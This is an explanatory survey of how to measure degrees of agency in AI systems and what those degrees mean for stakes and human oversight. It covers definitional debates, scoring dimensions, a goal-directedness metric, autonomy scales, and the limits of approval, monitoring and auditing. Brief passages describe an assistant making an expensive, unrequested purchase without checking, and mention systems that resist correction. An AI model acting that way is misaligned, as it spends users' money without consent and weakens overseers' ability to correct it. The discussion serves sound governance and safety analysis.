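# Degrees of agency in AI systems: placing a system on the scale and judging what its place means for stakes and oversight

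## What it means for an AI system to have more or less agency

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or buying things, and that works out for itself which actions to take. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to text with more text. Systems differ widely in how well they fit this description, so many researchers speak of degrees of agency. A search engine answers one query and waits for the next. A coding agent may work on a software project for hours after a one-line request. A system at the far end of the scale would be able to copy itself to other machines and pay its own running costs with no human involved.

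The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition concerns the result and Anthropic's concerns who controls the method, so a fixed script that files someone's expenses every month would arguably meet only OpenAI's.

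### Agency, autonomy, capability and permission

Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by acting on the world without step-by-step instructions. Some authors use "agenticness" to mean much the same thing. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) uses that word because "agency" raises philosophical questions about intention and morality that engineers do not need to answer.

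Autonomy, the degree to which a system operates without a human taking part, is only one component of agency. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with factory robots. Many are highly autonomous, but they never leave the factory and affect only the product on the line. Chan and colleagues conclude that such robots have no agency, though on a graded view it seems more consistent to say that they have very little. Conversely, a system that plans a whole research project from a single sentence, but stops for approval before every action, has low autonomy and still pursues a goal to a considerable degree.

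A system's capability is what it can do if allowed to try, while its permission is what the developer, deployer or user lets it do without asking. A strong model behind a plain chat window could plan a company's move to a new database and write all the code for it, but it cannot run the code because the deployer has given it no tools.

Human organisations routinely separate capability from permission, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission*. An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, apply the same thinking to software: capability sets an upper bound on what a system could do, and the company separately decides how much of that to allow. They held one of their own data engineering agents well below the level its abilities would have supported. They add that a weaker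 system can reasonably get more freedom if its scope is tight enough. Permission can change in an afternoon with a new setting, so anyone who judges a system only by what it does today may be mistaking its current permissions for its capability.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop. It answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to use a tool, such as a web search, but it cannot carry out the request. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, does that.

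*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it asks for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message for the user, which may take hundreds of tool calls. The main product is often the code the agent has changed on the computer, and the final message is little more than a notice that the agent has finished.

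Each part of this arrangement extends what the system can do without being asked. Chan and colleagues use the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and takes the notes. A language model with a search tool can fetch the papers itself. Running it in a loop adds feedback, so it can use what it reads in one paper to choose the next query. Access to files lets it write the review. The growing prompt serves as short-term memory, which Codex condenses when it gets too long, and a store outside the model can keep notes for another day. The user then supplies only a topic. Chan and colleagues observe that the user of such a system would not need to say which papers are relevant, and would not be able to. This saves the user work but removes a point at which they might have caught a bad choice.

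*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "agency" to mean roughly a system's reach, and counts a new tool as adding agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish in the task at hand. A payment card adds a lot, but a second search engine that returns the same pages adds nothing.

An agent's permissions also depend on its harness. Bolin notes that the first prompt in Codex specifies which folders the model may write to and when it should ask before running a command. The built-in command tool runs in a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer. Tools from other suppliers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits, so anyone who wants to know what the agent may do has to check every tool it can call.

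### Thermostats, chess computers and people

Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed about ten competing definitions of an agent in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* and then proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. Humans are at the high end of the scale, with many senses, many possible actions and conflicting drives. A thermostat, with one or two senses and a single action, is at the low end. It still meets every condition, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as a risk of offering any definition.

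Their definition excludes some programs. A payroll program's output does not normally change what the program receives next, and the program runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document typically fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects text as someone types might pass. By these standards, a model that answers a single question looks much like the payroll program, but the same model in an agent loop does not, because the result of each action becomes part of its next input.

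Bent also combines a threshold with a scale. To count as an agent, a system must make lasting changes to its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of the state of things between interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet these conditions. Systems that do can be more or less agentic along several dimensions.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what an object will do. One can predict from its physics, or from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour it is set for. When both are impractical, one can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which treats the object as a rational agent. One works out what the object ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. This works well on people, and it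 works on a chess computer, which will not take your knight if doing so would mean losing a rook a few moves later.

We could apply the intentional stance to anything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly like a thing that wants to stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing wants to it gives us no prediction that we did not already have. The stance is useful for a chess computer, since hardly anyone could predict its moves by tracing the circuits. Dennett finds "no magic moment" between the thermostat and the human being at which real representation of the world begins, only differences of degree. Those differences are very large, and Dennett warns that understanding a simple system tells us very little about how a complex one works inside.

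*Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI safety, arguing that people should ask how much sense it makes to treat a given system as an agent instead of debating whether future systems will "be agents". This seems right but incomplete, because agency involves more than being predictable in terms of goals. The chess computer, for example, does very well on Dennett's test but can only play chess.

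### Agency without consciousness, and without excuses

Agency in this sense does not imply that an AI system has experiences. Some philosophers tie agency to consciousness or emotion. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) repeats a standard philosophical definition of agency as the capacity to act intentionally. Chan and colleagues explicitly set consciousness and moral agency aside. Their usage is closer to that of economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent without saying how to do it.

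Chan and colleagues report that some critics consider AI agency a harmful myth. These critics argue that talk of what "the AI decided" encourages people to think that these systems came about without human intervention. They say it also draws attention away from the companies that built and deployed the systems, and hides the often badly treated workers whose labour makes them possible.

Chan and colleagues agree with nearly all of this but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that responsibility does not pass to the system just because the system acts. The law already holds employers liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and a developer or deployer can be responsible for an AI system in a similar way. They also think that denying AI agency does harm. It makes it easier to believe that designers fully control what their systems do, which is often false of systems that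 learn, and people who rule out AI agency in principle will not notice when they are handing over their own agency.

The reply is logically sound, since one can say both that a system acted and that its owner is to blame. Whether ordinary readers keep both points in mind is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents mostly held the developers morally responsible, which is mildly reassuring. But we can't infer from it how courts or companies will behave when money is at stake.

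### Forms of human oversight

People can oversee an agent at different moments. They can approve each step before it happens, which engineers call having a human in the loop. They can watch the agent run and step in when something looks wrong, which puts the human "on the loop". They can set limits and stopping conditions before the run begins, which is called anticipatory oversight. Or they can review the record afterwards. With a coding agent, this might mean confirming every command, following the log and being ready to stop the agent, giving it a copy of the project and no internet connection, or reading through the changes after it finishes.

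Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, finds that steering beforehand, monitoring in real time and auditing afterwards are all necessary but limited. Each approval takes attention, and people who approve many requests tend to stop examining them (approval fatigue). Monitoring works only when harm unfolds slowly enough for someone to react. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless taxi, which sometimes has only a split second to avoid an accident and cannot consult anyone. Limits set in advance work at any speed, but they cover only what somebody foresaw. An audit can explain why an archive was deleted, but it cannot restore the archive.

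Users move between these forms as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users of its coding agent approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted more often when something seemed unusual. Someone who counted only approvals would have concluded that oversight was declining. A more useful measure is oversight capacity, which is the share of a system's harmful actions that humans can notice, understand, and stop or undo in time.

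### The two-part claim

Much writing about AI agents rests on the claim that more agency raises the stakes and lowers oversight capacity. The stakes are how much harm a system could do in a given deployment, counting likelihood, severity and reversibility. Zheng and colleagues assert that as autonomy increases, human control becomes less direct and the consequences of failure become harder to contain. Chai and Railton hold that autonomy reduces human control or oversight. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* makes a similar point about the company's own products, where less oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what the user wanted. These are reasoned judgements by people who build or study such systems, not measurements.

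When greater agency both raises the harm a system's actions would be expected to do and lowers the share of it that people catch, the two effects multiply. Let H be the expected harm if nobody stepped in, and c the share of it that people catch. The harm that gets through is H × (1 − c). Suppose, for illustration, that H is 100 units and people catch 95% of it, so 5 units get through. If a more agentic system raises H tenfold and people catch only half, 500 units get through. That is a hundred times as much, though either change alone would have raised it only tenfold. The calculation depends on weighting each action by its harm when measuring c. Otherwise, a person who catches ninety typing errors but misses one wire transfer would appear to be overseeing the system well.

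After an ordinary failure, people can review what happened, repair the damage and set better limits for the next run. A large enough catastrophe leaves nothing to repair, and reviewing it afterwards doesn't help, so oversight has to work before it happens.

If autonomy means operating without a human taking part, then more autonomy means fewer human approvals by definition, so that part of the claim should not count as a discovery. The open question is whether good limits, monitoring and the ability to undo things can make up for the lost approvals. The other part of the claim, that stakes rise with agency, is not automatically true, because stakes depend heavily on where a system works. Zheng and colleagues compare a coding agent that saves its changes to a version-control system, where a person can restore the earlier version, with an agent that issues commands to an industrial chemical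 process. The two agents could have the same model, loop and freedom from supervision, but only the one controlling the chemical process could release something that nobody can recover.

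## Choosing the dimensions on which to score agency

Anyone who scores a system's agency must first decide what to count. A driverless taxi can cross a city on its own, but it can only drive. A chatbot can discuss tax law, translate a poem and debug a program, though a person has to act on its answers before they affect the world. Which of them ranks as more agentic depends on the dimensions scored. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares a Waymo taxi with ChatGPT-3.5 on four dimensions. The taxi scored higher on three of them, and the chatbot scored higher on the fourth, the range of tasks it could handle.

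A single scale would hide this difference. *Active Inference* (2026) objects that linear levels make autonomy look like one spectrum. It quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as saying that autonomy measures "must encompass many dimensions and serve many audiences".

### What the main proposals count

Starting from delegation, Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, particularly in combination. Each is a matter of degree. Underspecification means the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it. Directness of impact means its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness means it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning means it is designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to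 make long-range predictions.

The four dimensions have no units or weights, but they do explain the verdict on factory robots, which have plenty of directness and little of the other three. They leave out the importance of what the system acts on, so an agent that reorders a music playlist and an agent that adjusts a hospital drip could score the same on all four.

Success matters more in the definition that Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, wrote for OpenAI. For them, a system is agentic to the degree that it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They divide this into four components:

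- **Goal complexity:** how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about both law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions into those two subjects.
- **Environmental complexity:** how complicated the settings are in which the system can succeed, for example because they involve several parties, long periods or many tools. An expert at every board game has more of it than a chess program.
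- **Adaptability:** how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a rule-based system.
- **Independent execution:** how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than an ordinary car.

Bent points out that this list overlaps heavily with that of Chan and colleagues, since independent execution resembles directness of impact and goal complexity resembles long-term planning. Neither list measures how dangerous an action is. Opening one valve in a chemical plant can be dangerous, even though it is a simple goal in a simple environment.

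Kasirzadeh and Gabriel fill that gap with efficacy, the ability to perceive an environment and change it. Efficacy depends on how much control the system has over outcomes and how consequential the environment is. They contrast an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that carries out trades worth millions. A system that can only observe scores zero in any environment. For other systems, the score is lowest in simulated environments, higher in "mediated" ones, where humans carry out the system's suggestions, and highest in physical ones.

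Their other three dimensions are autonomy in the usual sense, goal complexity and generality. They explain goal complexity with a maze, which gets harder with more steps, more choices at each junction and more things to do in parallel. Goals also become more complex when the system must balance several aims or achieve one thing without letting another happen. Generality is the ability to work across different roles, contexts and kinds of task.

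The three kinds of environment fit current software agents badly. A program that wires money from a bank account is not in a simulation, does not handle physical objects and needs no human to complete the transfer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools mainly in the mediated category, but note that it could also act more directly through other programs. They present the scheme as a rough guide and suggest that it might also need to include speed, scale and reversibility.

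Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, score a system's dispositions. They want a concept of agency independent of intelligence, and they chose the three dimensions they found most often in the literature. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and ways of deciding from one task to the next. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when an attempt fails. The dimensions leave out tools, permissions and surroundings, so an agent in a sealed test environment could score as high as one with a company's passwords.

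None of these proposals gives much weight to whether a system acts on its own initiative. Shavit and colleagues explicitly separate agenticness from self-motivation, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include self-generated goals only at the top of their goal-complexity scale. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) makes self-initiated activity central. Its seven dimensions cover behaviors such as thinking without a prompt, contacting people unasked and setting one's own objectives.

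Self-starting is easy to overstate, though. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) examined the Bank of Singapore's claim that agentic systems can "independently start tasks" and found that the bank's own tool did nothing until an employee uploaded documents.

### Counting or excluding capability

Suppose a developer gives an agent a stronger model without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. Under Shavit and colleagues' definitions, the agent's score rises because it can now achieve harder goals in more settings. Under Boddy and Joseph's, the score need not change unless the new model is also harder to redirect or asks fewer questions.

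Shavit and colleagues' components of agenticness overlap with generality and performance, although they describe agenticness as conceptually distinct from both. "How wide a range of goals" concerns generality, and "reliably achieve" concerns performance.

One of their examples shows how much this choice affects a score. A user who does not live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If agency means achieving goals, this purchase lowers the assistant's score. If agency means a tendency to keep going, the assistant should score high on independent operation because it spent a large sum without checking. The second score is more useful to someone worried about harm, since an incompetent agent can lose as much of a user's money as a competent one.

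Boddy and Joseph do not manage to exclude intelligence completely either, because a system needs some intelligence to make *reasonable* assumptions or to find a new strategy when the old one fails. If their definition is read literally, the cheesecake assistant might even score lower on agency because of its poor judgement.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also disagree with Boddy and Joseph about measurement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, compared with the effort humans need. Boddy and Joseph list the same line of research among the benchmarks that conflate intelligence with agency. Both positions are defensible, because task length measures capability, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the score to include.

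The metrics that Lassiter and Bent collected for Bent's five dimensions of agenticness lend some support to Boddy and Joseph's complaint. One of them, the Tool Dexterity Index, adds one point each time an agent makes the best use of a tool, subtracts one for each misuse and half a point each time the agent ignores a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that uses its tools recklessly would score low, even though it might need the closest oversight.

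Boddy and Joseph propose measuring disposition without measuring success by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers used such probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Boddy and Joseph hypothesise that "agency sliders" could read and change their three dimensions in the same way, and that regulators could then set limits on them. They have not tested this, and they do not claim that three dimensions are enough.

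| Proposal | Would a stronger model raise the score? | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Partly, mainly through underspecification | How much harm the setting allows |
| Shavit and colleagues | Yes, on all four components | How dangerous the setting is, as opposed to how complex |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Yes, on goal complexity and generality, and partly on efficacy | Persistence; a clear place for direct digital action |
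| Boddy and Joseph | Not by design, though the definitions assume some skill | Tools, permissions and setting |

An assessor can record capability in a separate column so that, if a score changes after an update, it is clear whether the system became more able or more inclined to act alone.

### Goal-directedness as a number

Most of these dimensions exist only as descriptions or coarse steps. Goal-directedness is an exception, because several researchers have expressed Dennett's intentional stance mathematically.

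*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a "device". A device description is a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "turn when there is a wall in front". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best step towards it. The paper gives the two kinds of description equal starting odds, then uses Bayes' rule to update the odds as a triangle moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons.

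The odds favored the device description by more than two hundred million to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and the agent description by more than 900 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon. The triangle also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because reaching the balloon at all was hard. The simple turning rule predicted the path of a wall-following triangle far better than a goal of avoiding the walls did, even though the triangle might seem to have that goal.

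This gives a probability, not a degree of agency. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions of it are about equally simple. Even odds would mean that we are unsure which description is better, not that the thermostat is half an agent. Longer observation also tends to push the probability towards 0 or 1, no matter how weak the agent is.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent causally, as a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. This definition gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent.

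MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built on both approaches to get a continuous score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In words, it is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing blindly. In symbols:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

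Here d is a decision the system makes, s is the information it has at that point, and n is the number of options. The model m assigns a probability m(d | s) to the choice. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The maximum runs over a restricted set of models, which contains, for each achievable average level of success, the model that reaches that level while otherwise choosing as randomly as it can. This restriction keeps assumptions beyond the goal itself out of the models.

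The simplest case is a choice between two actions. MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Say the mouse takes the better action with probability p. Each model in the set takes it with some probability q, so its average log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Blind guessing scores ln ½, or −ln 2. The model with q = p predicts best, which leaves:

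MEG = ln 2 − entropy(p), where entropy(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. It is greatest when p is 0.5 and zero when the mouse always does the same thing relative to the cheese.

| Probability of the better action | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

The scale is far from linear. A mouse that does slightly better than chance scores close to zero, and going from 0.9 to 1 adds nearly as much to the score as going from 0.5 to 0.9.

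A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is no accident either. They note that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

Scores also grow with the size of the task. Ten separate choices like this one, all made perfectly, would score 6.9, so systems should be compared only on the same task. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score. A goal that the system cannot influence always scores zero.

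MacDermott and colleagues calculated the score of the best possible behaviour in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they widened the target from one square to three, the score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more ways of behaving now led to success, which made success weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When they instead let an algorithm search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The system was heading for the nearest target squares, a narrower goal than the official one.

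The measure does not settle the dispute about capability, because a low score can reflect either weak pursuit or weak ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell scores low if it often goes the wrong way, even if it tries hard. Calculating the score requires being able to run other behaviours in the same environment, and may be intractable for large systems. The score also depends on which outcomes the assessor examines, so it may be misleadingly low if the system pursues something nobody thought to measure. Any system that behaves deterministically can get the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it produces.

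They suggest that examining a network's internal workings could eventually help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of how agents behave in environments altered in controlled ways with probes of what the models represent internally. For now, MEG is better suited to small, controlled tests than to rating commercial products.

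### Whether autonomy comes in degrees

Osmond and Jego reject the idea of a scale. They surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and name the "levels of autonomy" fallacy as one of the recurring errors. They argue that a language model that answers once differs in architecture from a model that calls tools in a loop, and that gradually removing human supervision does not turn the first into the second. On their account, a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has "zero agency", while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database is "highly agentic".

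They also worry that if legislators reserve the word "agentic" for the top of a scale, simpler agents that already have a loop and tools could escape regulation. They think regulators should audit the decisions developers make about tools, access and sandboxes.

Osmond and Jego's argument counts against any scale that measures only how often a human is present, but not against degrees of agency in general. A property can have a threshold and still vary above it, as in Bent's combination of a threshold with a scale. Osmond and Jego's own wording also suggests that agency comes in degrees, since "highly agentic" implies that something else could be slightly agentic. Elsewhere they write that a group of models without tools or a loop may have "very limited real-world agency", and they refer to "Level 3" agents.

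The threshold between having a loop and not having one is less sharp than it looks. A developer can limit a loop to one tool call or five thousand, and can require confirmation for every action, only for payments, or not at all. A person who pastes a chatbot's commands into a terminal and pastes the results back is completing the loop by hand. Replacing that person with ten lines of code changes the architecture, but how much this matters depends on what the commands can access and how carefully the person was reading them. It therefore makes sense to record whether there is a loop as a separate yes-or-no fact and to score the other dimensions by degree.

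### Where the observer draws the boundary

A deeper objection is that agency is not a property of the system alone. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of it depends on a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior choices by the observer. They start from a standard account with four conditions, and argue that each involves such a choice:

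- An agent has a boundary. A person holding a stick might end at the hand or at the tip of the stick, depending on the activity.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model contains such a source can depend on which variables the observer put into it.
- An agent has goals. As with Dennett's lectern, one can attribute a goal even to a rock, so the observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
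- An agent adapts. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of rule does.

Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically and say they have no formal proof, but the formal measures behave as they would predict. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge. MacDermott and colleagues show that *Discovering Agents* can find an agent in one version of a causal model and none in an essentially identical version, depending on how the modeller labels the variables. The score that MacDermott and colleagues propose also changes with the choice of outcomes.

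For AI products, where the system's boundary is drawn matters in practice. The bare model is not an agent, but the model with its harness, tools and stored passwords is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that one model's profile can vary hugely with its environment and tools, and they recommend regularly reassessing each deployment. A company could exploit this variation by publishing a low score for its model while selling a product that can spend its customers' money.

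A measurement that depends on a frame can still be useful. Speed is also relative to a frame, and traffic police measure it relative to the road. An assessor of agency can likewise choose the frame that fits the decision. If the decision is whether to deploy a product, the system's boundary should include everything that would run without further human action, and the outcomes considered should be the ones people care about. Within a chosen frame, a mouse that finds the cheese nine times out of ten is more goal-directed than one that finds it six times out of ten.

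Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but they mention Dennett's standard of usefulness as a candidate. Until somebody settles this, assessors should state the frame with each score and should not compare scores from different frames. The objection applies much less to estimates of harm, since a deleted database is gone in any frame.

### Matching dimensions to purposes

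Efficacy is the most informative dimension for deciding how strict the safety requirements should be, because it covers what the system can change and how much those changes matter. Autonomy is the most informative for deciding how closely to watch a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for a system that automates a single task, and continuous monitoring and a way to override for one that mostly runs on its own.

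Goal complexity indicates how hard it will be to check a system's work. People can compare a machine's summary of a document with human-written summaries, but they have no such benchmark for a long plan that trades several values against each other. Generality helps a regulator decide whether rules for one industry will be enough.

A product designer may need only two dimensions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* treats the user's role and the system's reach as independent axes because designers decide them separately. For instance, privacy law may limit reach by barring the system from certain data, while another rule may limit autonomy by requiring a person to make certain decisions.

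Researchers who want to isolate a cause need dimensions they can vary one at a time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varies a system's autonomy in its experiments while holding efficacy, generality and goal complexity fixed. Boddy and Joseph's goal persistence looks the most relevant to concerns about systems that resist correction, but nobody can rely on it until someone has shown that the probes work.

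A fair test of whether more agency raises the stakes and lowers oversight capacity would score agency on underspecification, planning, goal-directedness and persistence, and would measure harm and oversight separately. The score would leave out efficacy because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that higher efficacy values represent more potential impact "and hence associated risk". If efficacy were included, a finding that more agentic systems have higher stakes would only repeat that assumption. Including directness of impact would cause the same problem for findings about oversight.

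## Assigning a level of agency to a system

Rules, contracts and approval forms usually refer to levels, so an assessor who has scored a system on several dimensions normally has to combine the scores into one number. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) compares this with the body mass index. A formula combines a person's height and weight into one number, and thresholds at 25 and 30 mark where "overweight" and "obese" begin. Each step loses information. Someone 1.60 m tall who weighs 64 kg and someone 1.90 m tall who weighs 90 kg both have an index of about 25, and neither person's height or weight can be worked out from the index alone. The thresholds then put people at 24.9 and 25.1 in different categories, and people at 25.1 and 29.9 in the same one.

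Engin and Hand still think that people need categories to make decisions. They want the underlying dimensions to stay visible so that people can move the thresholds, as lenders do when they raise credit-score cut-offs in a recession. They also warn against moving the thresholds so often that nobody knows which rules apply. But many published scales for AI have no formula. An assessor reads five or ten descriptions and picks the closest match, so two assessors can weigh the same facts differently without noticing.

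### Scales based on the human's role

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up one of the earliest scales while reviewing how people control underwater vehicles remotely. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the machine does the whole task without help. The levels in between differ in who comes up with the options, who picks one, whether the human must approve the choice or can only veto it, and how much the computer reports afterwards. The scale covers only how work is divided between human and machine, so a machine that adjusts a camera and one that cuts a cable could both be at level 10.

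The best-known levels are for cars. *J3016* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels by whether a human or the system performs each part of the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No limits apply |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
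| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when alerted | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human could drive |

SAE International acknowledges that this ladder combines two separate things, the user's role and the system's operating conditions, "for simplicity". This can produce odd rankings. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run on enclosed courses for decades, count as Level 4. A car that handles open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather, but may ask the driver to take over, is only Level 3, even though it needs much better technology. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore has to include its operating conditions as well as its level.

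Under the SAE scheme, manufacturers assign a level based on what they designed the feature to do. The level isn't measured, because no practical set of tests could conclusively verify it. A driver who falls asleep with a Level 3 feature engaged is still officially the person who must take over. This is a sensible way to decide who was supposed to be in charge, but it doesn't show whether anyone would take over.

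*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also bases its levels on the human's role. It treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from the agent's capability.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Makes the plan and calls on the agent for particular tasks | Invoking or approving each action |
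| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | Taking over the agent's work at any point |
| L3 | Consultant | Supplies expertise and preferences when the agent asks | Giving detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| L4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Approving such actions and setting when the agent must ask |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off switch |

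Feng and colleagues imagine an agent with a fixed model and fixed tools to show that one agent could work at any of these levels. At each level, a user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At L1 the user decides what to look up, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked. At L2 they divide up a plan, with the agent reading reports and the user analysing data. If the agent hits a paywall, the user decides whether to get the article. At L3 the agent does most of the work but checks its references and direction with the user, who can pause it and ask for changes but cannot take over. At L4 it displays its plan without waiting for comments, and interrupts the user only for things like a login or a sign-off on the report's format. At L5 the user simply receives a finished report.

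The level names are easy to misread because they describe the user rather than the system. OpenAI's Operator, for example, is at L2, where the user is a collaborator.

Unlike SAE International, Feng and colleagues think outsiders could test a claimed level. In their proposed "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it doesn't, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent passes, and the kind of help it needed determines its level. This partly undermines their own separation of autonomy from capability, because the test could give the same low level to an agent whose developer made it ask for help and to one that is bad at the tasks. Lowering the required success rate would also raise an agent's level without any change to the agent.

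### Two scales instead of one

Some researchers have since split the single ladder in two. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* keeps the five user roles and adds five levels of reach, under the name "agency":

1. The model works only with material that the user supplies.
2. It has safe local tools, such as a sandbox for running code, but no access to outside systems.
3. It can read outside sources but cannot change them.
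4. It can write to outside systems in ways that are cheap to undo, for example by saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and official filings.

Reversibility belongs on this second scale because it is a property of the action. A payment is just as hard to get back whether or not a person approved it.

Rating reach and autonomy separately lets a designer trade one against the other. A system that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard has very high autonomy but can only read its outside sources. Another system updates official records, but only when a human operator triggers each step, so it has high reach and low autonomy. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, both systems are workable in regulated settings, while one with high reach and high autonomy is the hardest to deploy. As autonomy rises,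 people get fewer chances to correct mistakes, so the system's reach has to shrink to what the model can handle reliably. This reasoning is plausible, but the paper's curves showing the trade-off are sketched rather than fitted to data.

Zheng and colleagues instead separate capability (C1 to C5) from permission (A1 to A5). They compare the capability levels to jobs. A C3 system resembles a junior operator who can carry out an instruction such as "analyze this dataset". A C4 system resembles a senior operator who can work out the steps when told to "build a market analysis report". A C5 system resembles a plant manager. The permission levels describe what the human still has to do, from "hands on" at A1 through "eyes on" at A3 to "mind off" at A5.

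The capability rating sets a ceiling, and the company then chooses a permission level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

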